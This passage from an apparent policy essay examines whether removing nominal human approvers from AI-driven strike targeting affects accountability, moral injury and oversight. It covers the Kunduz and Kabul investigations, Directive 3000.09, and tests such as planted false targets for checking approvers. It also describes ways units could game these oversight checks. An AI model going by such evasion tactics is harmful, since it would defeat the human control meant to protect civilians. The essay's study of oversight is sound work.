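Some courts and legal systems accept recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial risk. Danaher explains that lawyers disagree about whether the commander must consider the risk substantial or whether it is enough that other people would. They also disagree about whether the commander must foresee harm to a specific group or only harm of that general kind. On the more demanding interpretations, someone who sincerely regards a 10% error rate as normal in war is not reckless.

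Command responsibility looks more promising. It makes commanders liable for crimes by subordinates under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Danaher notes that a commander can be liable for negligence without having known about the crimes, so the doctrine seems to suit an officer who carelessly trusts a machine.

But the doctrine is hard to apply to machines. It holds a commander liable for a subordinate's crime, and a machine can't commit one because it has no guilty mind. A commander could switch a machine off, but could not punish it in any meaningful sense. Danaher adds that if a machine's behaviour depends on sensor data and probabilities in ways nobody can predict, it may be unfair to say the commander should have known what it would do. Legislators could extend the doctrine to machines, but they would then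 have to decide how much uncertainty a reasonable commander may accept.

Removing the approver, who is a human subordinate, usually doesn't change whether the commander is guilty, because an approver who is honestly mistaken has not committed a crime. It does matter if the approver knew the strike was unlawful. Suppose an analyst recognises a school on the screen and confirms the strike anyway, and the commander finds out and does nothing. The analyst and the commander could both be guilty. If software had confirmed the strike, no subordinate would have committed a crime for the commander to ignore.

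Military discipline can punish less serious failings. American military law treats neglect as a form of dereliction of duty, so an officer who meant no harm can still face charges for failing to test a system or update a file, provided that doing so was the officer's duty. If a military removes its approvers without making anyone responsible for checking the error rate, a prosecutor may struggle to show that any officer neglected a duty to check it.

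### When the state pays

Victims' families can have a claim against a state even if no individual is guilty. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts often follow, the conduct of a country's armed forces counts as the conduct of the state. A government can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software, because its forces chose to use it.

A state is responsible for a strike only if it broke an obligation. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and an attacker who does so may have broken no rule even if the target turns out to be a civilian. Removing the approver could help victims show a breach, because government lawyers could no longer say that an analyst reviewed the file and would have to show that the system and its testing were good enough.

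Such a claim can be very hard to bring. National courts often refuse to hear cases about combat or foreign states, and the International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

Landmines are a useful precedent because they kill without anyone choosing the victim. After their war of 1998 to 2000, Eritrea and Ethiopia set up a claims commission, which ordered Eritrea to pay for deaths and injuries from mines. An article in Oxford Political Review attributes this to Eritrea's deployment of the mines and its duties after the war.

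The sum was $1.5 million, as the article reports, but the legal basis differed from the one it gives. In its *Final Award* (2009), the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission noted that it had already rejected, as unproven, each country's claim that the other had used mines unlawfully. It held Eritrea liable because Eritrea had violated the rules on going to war and because civilian casualties are a readily foreseeable result of using mines. Eritrea even owed compensation for casualties from mines Ethiopia had laid, within the areas and periods its liability covered.

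The award shows that a tribunal can order a state to pay without finding out who, if anyone, chose each victim. If a tribunal found the attack on Iran unlawful and reasoned in the same way, it might not need to know who approved the strike on the school in Minab. But the award does not establish that whoever deploys an unsupervised weapon must answer for its victims. Under its reasoning, an aggressor might owe compensation even for harm its enemy's drones caused, and a country that lawfully defended itself with unreliable drones might owe nothing.

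The amount was small, about $3,200 per casualty for the 124 deaths and 340 injuries Ethiopia counted. Ethiopia's claim had started from the victims' lost lifetime earnings, which it put at between $4,495 and $4,859 for each death in the Tigray region. The commissioners had reservations about the calculation. A more basic objection is that any method based on earnings requires little payment for killing poor people.

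An award also doesn't guarantee that victims get the money. The claims belonged to Ethiopia and Eritrea, and the commissioners had to ask both states how they intended to pass any damages on to civilians. According to VOA, Ethiopia won about $174 million and Eritrea about $161 million, so the two awards would largely offset each other. JURIST's *International arbitration commission splits Ethiopia-Eritrea border war damages* (2009) reports that Eritrea's government said it accepted the decision "without any equivocation".

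In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that these weapons could commit serious violations of the law of war without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She thinks states should be liable for such violations, which she calls war torts, even without proof that they started an unlawful war. She compares this to how the Industrial Revolution led to modern tort law, the branch of law that compensates people for injuries.

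Crootof's *War Torts* (2022) extends the proposal to any weapon and to lawful acts that harm civilians. Under this version, if Christo was a civilian, the state would owe his family compensation whether or not an analyst had confirmed his score. His family would not have to prove that the mistake was unreasonable, which they could hardly do without seeing the military's files.

States would have to agree to this, and those that carry out the most air strikes have the least reason to. Low payments would also do little to prevent mistakes. At the rate in the Eritrean case, 100 wrongful deaths would cost about $320,000, a small fraction of the price of one Tomahawk cruise missile. Even generous payments would not satisfy relatives who want the person responsible punished, but they would give the state a reason to improve its software, and the state could not avoid paying by putting an approver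 in the chain.

### When people did decide

A human decision may make punishment possible without making it likely. The United States has investigated several deadly mistakes in which people clearly decided to fire, and the results suggest how much accountability would be lost by removing the human approver.

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz for about half an hour, killing 42 people. The crew had meant to attack a nearby building that the Taliban had seized. Their targeting system directed them to an open field because the aircraft had moved off its planned course, so they looked for a building that matched the description and picked the hospital. The hospital was on the military's list of sites not to attack, but a headquarters that had the list did not realise in time what the crew was aiming at.

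In April 2016, the military announced that it had disciplined 16 people, including a general. Their punishments included removal from command, formal reprimands, counselling and retraining. Nobody faced a court martial. Investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but the military said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intentionally attacked a hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières called the punishments inadequate and kept asking for an independent investigation.

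On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in Kabul. The military had followed the car for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing an attack for Islamic State. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The Pentagon defended the strike at first, but admitted the mistake after journalists cast serious doubt on its account.

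General Kenneth McKenzie, who led Central Command and was the most senior commander in the operation, said publicly that he was fully responsible for the strike. The Air Force's inspector general found confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of the law. McKenzie and another senior general later made recommendations that did not include punishing anyone, and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted them in December.

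These cases suggest that we shouldn't expect blame to move up the chain of command just because a senior officer is willing to accept it. McKenzie spoke much as supporters of removing the approver would want a commander to speak. He lost nothing by doing so, and then had a say in what happened to everyone else.

Earlier mistakes also led to little punishment. The Pentagon disciplined nobody after the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, and the ship's captain later received a medal for his time in command. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and in a 1996 settlement the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. Nobody is publicly known to have been prosecuted for the Patriot accidents of 2003, although the dead were British and American airmen whose governments had strong reason to investigate.

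There was little accountability when humans decided, which weakens the objection that removing the approver would make it disappear. In most of these cases, the people closest to the trigger escaped formal punishment along with their superiors, which also complicates the worry that approvers will become moral crumple zones. An approver may still suffer if the public or the press turns on them, or if a military wants to protect someone more important, but these investigations don't show that the military will usually punish whoever pressed the button.

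Having humans in the chain made it easier to find out what had happened at Kunduz. Investigators interviewed more than 65 people, including those who had planned and carried out the attack. They could ask the crew why the hospital seemed to match the target's description, and the answers exposed mistakes in several parts of the chain. A nominal approver would be a less useful witness, because they often could not explain why the software picked the target.

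People made the decision to strike in both Kunduz and Kabul, but investigators found that they had broken the rules only at Kunduz, and the military disciplined people only there. An officer who signs for a system's settings would therefore need rules to follow, such as a maximum error rate or a limit on how old the intelligence may be. Without such rules, the next investigators could easily find errors but nobody to punish, as happened after Kabul.

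## What deciding, or not deciding, does to the operator

The American military disciplined 16 people over Kunduz and nobody over Kabul, but people who escape punishment still have to live with what they did. MacIntosh would remove nominal approvers partly to spare them guilt over killings they had no real say in. On a rival view, that guilt is useful, because people who expect to feel it are slower to kill.

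### Fear and guilt

An approver could suffer moral injury or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which Alexander (2025) distinguishes in *Conscientious Centaurs*. Moral injury is lasting distress from having done, failed to prevent or witnessed something one believes is wrong. It typically involves sorrow, shame and alienation, whereas PTSD is based more on fear and may involve flashbacks or being easily startled. Both can involve guilt and a loss of trust.

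The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay coined the term "moral injury" after treating Vietnam veterans. He meant the harm done when someone in authority betrays what is right, and later researchers added the harm people suffer from their own acts. Christo's analyst could suffer both kinds, the first from learning that commanders had allowed only three minutes to check the score, and the second from having confirmed it.

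People can suffer moral injury without having done anything wrong. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* notes that soldiers may feel they have violated their own moral beliefs even when they followed the rules of engagement. An approver's distress is therefore poor evidence that they deserve blame.

### What surveys of drone crews show

Nobody seems to have measured moral injury in operators who only nominally approve strikes. The closest evidence comes from drone crews, who are also far from danger but usually see much more of their targets. About 74% of the drone pilots whom a US Air Force officer interviewed had an emotional reaction to their first strike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

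Lasting illness is much less common. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2014) describes a study of 1,084 Air Force drone operators in which 4.3% reported moderate to extreme PTSD symptoms, compared with 10% to 18% of troops returning from deployment. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) found that 6.15% of 715 Air Force drone personnel met the PTSD symptom criteria. Everyone in that sample had experienced at least one traumatic event at work, which may explain the higher figure.

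*Post-traumatic stress disorder among U.S. Army drone operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) compared 2,856 enlisted drone operators with several hundred thousand other soldiers. After adjustment for other differences, the operators' risk of a PTSD diagnosis was 34% lower. But they were also 35% less likely to be screened, and those who were screened scored about the same as other soldiers. The lower risk of diagnosis may therefore be partly due to less screening.

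Comparisons of drone crews with the crews of ordinary military aircraft have produced mixed results. Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026) cites a review that found more psychiatric symptoms in drone crews, but a study that Alexander cites found no significant difference in diagnoses. DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025) reports that the annual defence bill passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to study drone operators' mental health, including moral injury and burnout.

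Operators who feel responsible for harm seem more likely to be distressed. In the 2019 study, personnel were more likely to meet the PTSD criteria the more often they had felt partly responsible for a bystander's injury or death, and also the more often they had watched enemy forces kill bystanders. *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 370 drone personnel on 16 kinds of combat event. Events that involved noncombatants or a sense of responsibility had especially strong links to moral injury, above all to distress at witnessing wrongs. These surveys can't show that feeling responsible caused the distress, because people who are already distressed may blame themselves more.

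If feeling responsible causes some of the harm, telling a nominal approver that they make the final decision could hurt them, even though they don't really make it. Taking the decision away might help, but less so if they still had to watch the strikes. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that crews who only carry out surveillance feel less guilt and shame than those who also strike, although their rates of diagnosed PTSD may be similar.

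### Knowing the reasons for a strike

Some drone crews cope by learning less about the people they kill. Dmytro Havinskyi, a former Ukrainian drone pilot, told Terajima that he tried not to look at a Russian soldier's face before the kill because it could stay with him (*'Never look at the face'*, 2026).

Blair and House (2017), in *Avengers in Wrath*, recommend that drone crews learn more about their targets. Dave Blair flew drones for the US Air Force, and Karen House counselled drone crews. They saw that, in strikes on some Islamic State leaders, crews who knew what a man had done and had time to discuss whether killing him was right could endorse the order and seemed to suffer less. They had expected strikes to disturb crews more when the crews knew the target better.

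Blair and House think the worst position is to see clearly that the target is a human being without knowing why he has to die. This is close to the position of Christo's analyst, who had read his posts but could not check why the software classified him as a soldier. If Blair and House are right, a military can protect approvers without removing them, by giving them better evidence and time to consider it.

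Their conclusions come from experience with particular squadrons, and they give no figures for how much distress this prevented. A military could also misuse the remedy by giving approvers a persuasive but false file, because an approver who is convinced that Christo was a killer may feel less distress even if he wasn't one. Good evidence might increase an approver's distress, for example if it shows that a strike was probably a mistake.

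### Would removal protect anyone?

Several writers have suggested that autonomous weapons would reduce moral injury. The military analyst Paul Scharre writes that if the weapons "bore the burden of killing", fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury. Alexander, a US Navy officer, disagrees because he thinks people can become morally "enmeshed" with the machines they use and so feel responsible for what the machines do.

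Alexander starts from the philosopher Bruno Latour's example of a chimpanzee using a stick to reach a banana. Latour treats the chimpanzee and the stick as acting together. Alexander thinks a Marine and a rifle are similar, because the Marine feels responsible for where a bullet lands even though he can't control it after firing. Alexander adds that soldiers become attached to robots. Bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named theirs, held something like funerals for destroyed ones and occasionally risked their lives to protect them.

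Alexander points out that people can feel guilty about things they did not control. The owner of a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian might feel this way, much like the lorry driver who feels agent-regret. A company commander may also feel responsible when a Marine commits a crime without orders. Alexander concludes that someone who deploys an autonomous weapon could suffer a moral injury if it kills unlawfully.

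The bomb-disposal robots are weak support for this, since grieving for a robot is different from feeling guilty about what it did. The comparison with a company commander is better, because a commander also sends out someone else who then makes decisions. But Alexander presents his argument as theoretical, and we can't use it to estimate how common such injuries would be. Fewer people might still suffer them than under the present arrangement.

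His argument shows that removing the approver may move the distress to someone else. If an officer sets the threshold at 7 and learns that 100 of the 1,000 people killed were civilians, that officer may feel worse than any one of the analysts would have. This seems fairer, since the officer had more control, but it hardly prevents moral injury.

Alexander also cites Jai Galliott's suggestion that operators may suffer moral injury because a system prevents them from acting on their own values. A nominal approver seems especially vulnerable to this. Removing the approver would end the problem for that person, but so would giving them the authority to refuse.

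### The blank cartridge and the second button

Executioners have long used methods that hide who did the killing. By tradition, one member of a firing squad gets a blank cartridge. Someone else loads the rifles and doesn't tell the marksmen which one has the blank, and they all fire together. Utah followed this practice in 2010, when five marksmen executed Ronnie Lee Gardner. Each could hope that his shot was harmless, although the chance was only one in five.

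The blank in a firing squad is meant to hide who fired the live rounds, both from the marksmen themselves and from each other, but whoever loaded the rifles may know. The marksmen may also be able to tell, since a blank usually has less recoil than a live round. When South Carolina executed Brad Sigmon by firing squad in 2025, all three shooters had live ammunition.

In the late 1980s, Missouri adopted a lethal-injection machine designed by Fred Leuchter. Two people each pressed a button, and a computer chose which button would release the drugs. The computer kept no record of the choice, so neither the operators nor an investigator could later find out whose button had released the drugs.

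These methods comfort the people who carry out executions, and perhaps make it easier to recruit them. They make no difference to the prisoner. They also don't seem to change anyone's responsibility, because each marksman fires at a living person, knowing that his rifle probably holds a live round. The one with the blank does not help cause the death, but only by luck, and he behaves no better than the others.

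Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame gives the same result. In this example, any one bullet would be fatal. If all five rifles are loaded, one marksman's shot would have been decisive only if the other four had not fired, so k is 4 and his degree of blame is 1/5. If one rifle has a blank, k is 3 for a marksman with a live round, so his degree of responsibility is 1/4. Before firing, each marksman has a 4/5 chance of having a live round, so his degree of blame is 4/5 × 1/4, which is again 1/5.

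A nominal approver's part looks larger than it is, whereas the marksman's looks smaller. Everyone knows the state decided to execute the prisoner, and only the individual marksman's contribution is hidden. In Christo's case, the record shows that a particular analyst confirmed the strike, but it may not show who chose the threshold or the three-minute limit. This arrangement comforts commanders, designers and the public, but leaves the analyst with the guilt.

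The analyst's uncertainty also differs from the marksmen's. The marksmen know who will die and why, but not whose bullet will kill him. The analyst is unsure whether Christo was a soldier, despite knowing who confirmed the strike. A military could comfort its analysts by having two confirm each strike and hiding whose confirmation counted, but each would then have less reason to check carefully, and neither would know any more about Christo.

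### Whether the burden restrains anyone

In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic defend the idea that only a human decision-maker can feel the moral weight of killing. Heller denies that a decision to kill requires someone who suffers psychologically. He seems right that such suffering has no value in itself, since the analyst's guilt afterwards does nothing for Christo. The prospect of guilt could still be valuable if it made approvers more careful.

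Feeling for the people on the screen does sometimes seem to restrain crews. Blair and House describe a pilot, himself a parent, who waited hours for a targeted man to walk far enough from the man's child for a clean shot. The pilot then watched the child try to put his father's body back together, and asked another crew to take over. But they also found that crews who believed in a strike became more determined to carry it out. After years of strikes, some crew members could not remember everyone they had killed. An approver who confirms dozens of targets a day might become numb much sooner.

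In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, Güneysu worries about a slower change, which he calls moral deskilling. "Deskilling" comes from studies of factory workers whose crafts disappeared when machines took over. The philosopher Shannon Vallor applied the idea to soldiers, arguing that people acquire moral skills through repeated practice. If soldiers stop making difficult decisions about killing, they may become worse at making them.

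Critics say that soldiers will become "differently skilled", or that the worry about moral deskilling is speculative. Güneysu replies that researchers have documented deskilling in civilian work, such as nursing. He also sees early signs of moral deskilling in the conduct of Israeli soldiers in Gaza. The evidence from Gaza is weak, because he attributes that conduct partly to harsh rules of engagement and the great imbalance of power, and accepts that isolating the effect of AI will take more research.

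Even if Güneysu is right, keeping a nominal approver would not help much. An analyst who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male mainly gets practice in saying yes, and none in deciding whether the target should die.

Approvers may also feel less sympathy for people whom software selects, if they react like participants in the hiring study that Hill and Gerras cite. But the algorithm in that study selected job applicants for something good, so the effect on targets could be larger or smaller.

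### Someone who can refuse

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a decision he made while leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. In August 2009, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was approaching, and his snipers and machine-gun team reported enemy movement. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

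Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions in the reports might have prevented the mistake. He still wants people to make the lethal decisions in close ground combat, because he thinks machines can't judge what a person in a chaotic street is doing. His own case is poor evidence that people judge better, since he got it wrong. But it does show that a person with real control can take responsibility for a decision. Ramos could have refused to authorise the shooting or asked for another report, so it made sense for him to call the decision his own. If Christo's analyst said the same, it would be admirable but misleading.

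The power to refuse is valuable only if an approver can recognise a reason to refuse. Petrov had such a reason in 1983, but a nominal approver rarely will. Even if the approver refuses, a more willing colleague may approve the strike. The power also loses most of its value if refusing would end the approver's career.

Nominal approvers may be better placed to refuse the work as a whole than to reject individual targets. They may know that strikes rely on old data, or that their commanders accept a high error rate, even if they can't tell which targets are wrong. In 2014, 43 veterans and reservists of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, publicly refused to take part in further operations against Palestinians. One person's refusal is easy to ignore, but a military that needs hundreds of approvers would struggle if many of them refused. If it removed them, it could keep striking with the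 cooperation of far fewer people.

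## How to tell real control from nominal control

The record of a strike contains an approver's name whether that person could have recognised a bad strike and stopped it or could only confirm it. A nominal approver can therefore easily satisfy a rule that requires only that a human decide, and the main American rule does not even require a human decision.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The central requirement of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) defines this judgment as involvement in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander who chose the area, the hours and the kind of target for an autonomous drone could therefore comply without approving each strike or looking at any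 individual target.

According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official claimed in June 2026 that the directive has always kept a human operator in the loop. The directive's text does not require this. The official also said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using AI lawfully. A nominal approver might therefore have to answer for a decision even though the directive never guaranteed them the means to make it well.

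The directive even gives a military a reason to keep a nominal approver. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. A weapon that attacks only what an operator has selected can skip this review if it has no autonomous mode.

Suppose a military lets a drone attack anyone in Christo's town with a score of at least 7. The directive would treat the drone as autonomous, because its targets are a general class and not a specific group that an operator has picked, so the senior officials would have to review it. If an analyst confirms each name first, the drone can count as semi-autonomous and avoid the review, even if the analyst spends only 20 seconds on each name.

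The directive requires the operator to keep control over the selection, but it does not define that control or set a minimum time or standard of evidence. It therefore gives little support to the objection that such an analyst has not really selected anyone. Its rules for the operator's screen cover how the weapon works and what it is doing, which would not have helped anyone find out whether Christo was a soldier.

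The directive covers only weapon systems, so it may not apply to the software that produced his score. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, a Washington think tank, propose that the definition of an autonomous weapon include the software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the drone that carries the explosive. They mainly want the United States to field such software faster, but their definition would also bring it under the directive's testing rules. Testers could still pass the software without checking whether an analyst has time to disagree with it.

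The directive may already have changed. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. That period ended on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The memorandum also orders yearly reviews and calls for AI that is controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it. As with Santoro's monitoring of whole operations, people can do this without judging Christo in particular.

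A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to warn against a rushed update. He asked, among other things, how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems. In asking this, he at least recognised that bad advice can kill people even when the weapon works perfectly.

### Congress, Anthropic and Geneva

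In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to add detail in its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft kept the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment but required that people be able to supervise a system, stop an attack and take manual control. The military would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a central repository would collect failures and near misses. NOTUS adds that the bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks unless people exercised appropriate judgment, which would cover decision-support software, though the bill doesn't define that judgment.

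The records could matter more to an approver than the power to stop an attack. Christo's analyst could have stopped the strike by rejecting the score, but saw no reason to. With good records, an investigator could at least establish whether anything on the screen should have made the analyst doubt it.

These provisions soon stalled. The House passed its own version of the defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk. Legis1 reports that a Senate vote to begin debate failed. Around the start of September, the committee's text was still a proposal.

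Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had clashed with the AI company Anthropic over weapons that attack without human approval. On 9 January Hegseth ordered the department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon rejected the company's limits on 27 February, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). It also took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against Anthropic.

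When the war with Iran began the next day, Anthropic's model Claude helped orchestrate the first 24 hours of attacks, according to reports cited by NOTUS. A limit on fully autonomous weapons does not rule out this use if a person approves each strike. Anthropic's limit would have made it harder for the military to remove that person, but it would not have given them more time or better evidence.

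A draft text in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", so the amount required depends on the context. British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. A government could accept either phrase without changing how long its analysts spend on a target.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a week-long conference in Geneva ended in November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. A group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028 before states decide whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons. The convention works by consensus, so any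 one of its 128 parties can block a treaty. Jurist reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement.

Even a binding treaty might do nothing about nominal approval. If it banned only weapons that attack without human intervention, a state could comply by adding someone to confirm each target. To prevent this, the treaty would have to specify what that person must be able to do, and inspectors would need a way to check this.

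### Signs of control that an inspector could check

Time is the easiest thing to measure, since software can log how long an approver has a file open. A very short review of a complicated file is good evidence of nominal control, but averages can obscure short reviews. If an approver spends 20 seconds on each of 90 targets and an hour on each of ten others, the average is over six minutes, so an inspector should ask for the whole distribution. A long review is weak evidence of real control, because approvers can leave a file open while they do something else, and at Minab more time with the same outdated file might have changed nothing.

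An inspector could also ask whether the approver has any information that does not come from the system. Christo's posts had contributed to his score, so the analyst who reread them in machine translation was mostly reviewing evidence the software had already used. A report from a patrol would have been a better check.

A unit can make its evidence look independent by counting reports instead of original sources. Five reports that Christo is a soldier are worth little more than one if they all come from the same intercepted phone. A second analyst also adds less than it seems if they see the score before forming an opinion, because automation bias may lead them to agree with it. The inspector has to trace each piece of evidence to its origin, which the records in the Senate draft would make easier.

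The refusal rate is only informative alongside the software's error rate. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and approvers refuse 1% of all recommendations, they stop at most a tenth of the mistakes. If only 1% are wrong, the same refusal rate could mean they catch every mistake. Commanders can also raise the refusal rate by setting a quota or by adding targets that anyone would reject. An approver under pressure to show independence can refuse a few strikes on empty warehouses and still approve every strike on a person.

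How a unit handles refusals may matter more than how often they occur. Suppose each approver would refuse 60% of the wrongful strikes, but the unit passes a refused file to a second colleague and then a third, and strikes if any of them approves. If they judge independently, all three refuse only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, of the wrongful strikes, so together they are a much weaker check than one approver whose refusal is final. A unit could hide this by recording refusals as postponements and resubmitting the same person under a new file number, so an inspector should track decisions by target rather than by file number.

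Approvers also need protection when they refuse a strike. A written rule against punishing them is a start, but a commander can get around it by giving them the worst shifts or by rating everyone on how many targets they clear. Comparing the later careers of approvers who refused with those of approvers who did not would reveal some of these indirect penalties, if there are enough refusals to compare. If nobody in a unit has ever refused, the absence of punishments there is not evidence that refusal is protected. But if approvers risk blame for approving and never for refusing, they may start to refuse sound strikes.

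The most direct measure is the share of mistaken recommendations that approvers catch, but militaries seldom learn which recommendations were mistaken. A unit could report 40 caught errors without knowing whether its approvers had missed 10 or 1,000, or it could count every refusal as a caught error. One way to measure the share is to test approvers with some recommendations that are known to be wrong.

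### Planting false targets

Airport security already does something like this. Software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, a knife or a bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was fake. Supervisors can see how many of the fake threats each screener finds.

A military could similarly slip in files on invented people whom the software has scored as soldiers but whom the evidence, properly read, shows to be civilians. The launch system would have to block any strike on them. Suppose that an approver sees 60 of these files, mixed in with real ones, and confirms them all. If her true catch rate is p, the chance that she misses all 60 is (1 − p)^60, assuming that she is equally likely to catch each one and that the results are independent. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on her catch rate:

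p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

An approver with a true catch rate above about 5% would miss all 60 mistakes less than one time in 20, and one with a true rate of 20% would do so less than once in half a million tests.

The bound depends heavily on the number of planted files:

| False targets planted, none caught | 95% upper bound on the catch rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

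A commander who doesn't want to know how often approvers catch mistakes could plant only ten files and then point out that the result is compatible with a catch rate of 25%. Commanders could also make the planted mistakes too easy, for example by including a building with a red cross on its roof, or tell approvers which night the test will take place. Approvers might learn to recognise planted files by a quirk in their formatting. An approver could also pass by refusing many targets. If she refused half of all files at random, she would catch about 30 of the 60 planted mistakes, so the unit should also plant sound targets and count how many she refuses.

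The planted mistakes also have to resemble the real ones, because an approver might notice every child on the screen but miss every outdated record. If the 60 files contain 20 mistakes of each of three kinds and she misses them all, the upper bound on her catch rate for any one kind is 14%.

The comparison with airports is imperfect because a planted gun is visible in the X-ray image, whereas a real targeting file may contain nothing that reveals the mistake. If planted mistakes are easier to spot than real ones, the test will overstate how well the approver catches real ones. People also tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Frequent planted mistakes may therefore make her more careful than usual, which is useful if the military keeps planting them but makes the test results misleading if it stops afterward.

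Such tests are also risky, because a screener who wrongly suspects one might let a real weapon through, and an approver who assumes the target is invented might confirm a real strike. The military would have to tell approvers to treat every file as real, and might have to drop the method if approvers could not do so.

### What a score of zero implies

The result measures how many mistakes the approver catches, not why she misses the others, so it can't establish whether she deserves blame. The unit could learn more by changing her conditions. If she catches 36 of another 60 when she has ten minutes per file and a translator, she can evidently do the job, and the commander who denied her those things bears more responsibility than she does. If her colleagues caught 30 of the original 60 with the same three minutes per file, she may have been confirming files without reading them. That would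 be a reason to blame her, unless nobody had trained her or someone had ordered her to hurry.

It also matters who sees the result. An approver who learns that she caught nothing can no longer assume that her confirmation protects people like Christo. If she could report the problem but carries on as before, she knowingly takes a risk. The commander's position changes even more, because commanders can usually slow the strikes. A commander who reads the result and still tells the public that a person checks every target is deceiving them, and can hardly blame the approver for the next mistake.

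Whether to keep her as a safety check depends on how many wrongful strikes she could stop by catching up to 5% of mistakes. In 1,000 recommendations with 100 mistakes, she would stop about five at most, but in 13,000 with the same error rate, she could stop up to 65. The test can't rule out a benefit that large, or show that she would stop any. Before removing her, the military would need to run a larger test and find out whether better conditions would raise her catch rate. If they raised it to 60%, removing her would mean losing a far better check than she has provided so far.

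### Other reasons to have a person there

Catching mistakes is only one reason to want a person in the chain. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that most policy proposals rely on human control or judgment to reduce risk without distinguishing the ways people can exercise it. Her taxonomy separates the purpose of human involvement (why we want a person there), its type (what kind of involvement we want from them) and its target (what the policy governs). PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute where she works, quotes her as saying that effective governance is impossible "unless we are explicit about why we want humans involved".

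The approver who caught none of the 60 has failed as a safety check. She has probably also failed if her role was to show respect for each target. If her role was to be someone who deserves blame for mistakes, she has probably failed at that too, unless the misses were her own fault.

A reviewer with only nominal control may still be useful as a witness. She could tell investigators, for example, how many files she saw in an hour, that the translator was never available, and that her supervisor told her to stop asking for photographs. To assess her usefulness as a witness, inspectors should find out whether she may keep notes and speak to investigators, and what happened to the last person who complained, rather than count how many planted mistakes she catches.

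A witness does not need to approve anything, though. A military could appoint an observer who sees the same files as the analyst and can report problems outside the chain of command, but who is never recorded as having made the decision. This would keep the benefit of a witness without pretending that anyone had judged the strike.

Legislators might also want approvers because, like the members of Unit 8200, they can refuse to take part in a campaign. An observer would not serve this purpose, because the strikes could continue without one. Approvers would serve it even if they could not tell a wrong target from a right one, as long as they were free to leave and hard to replace.
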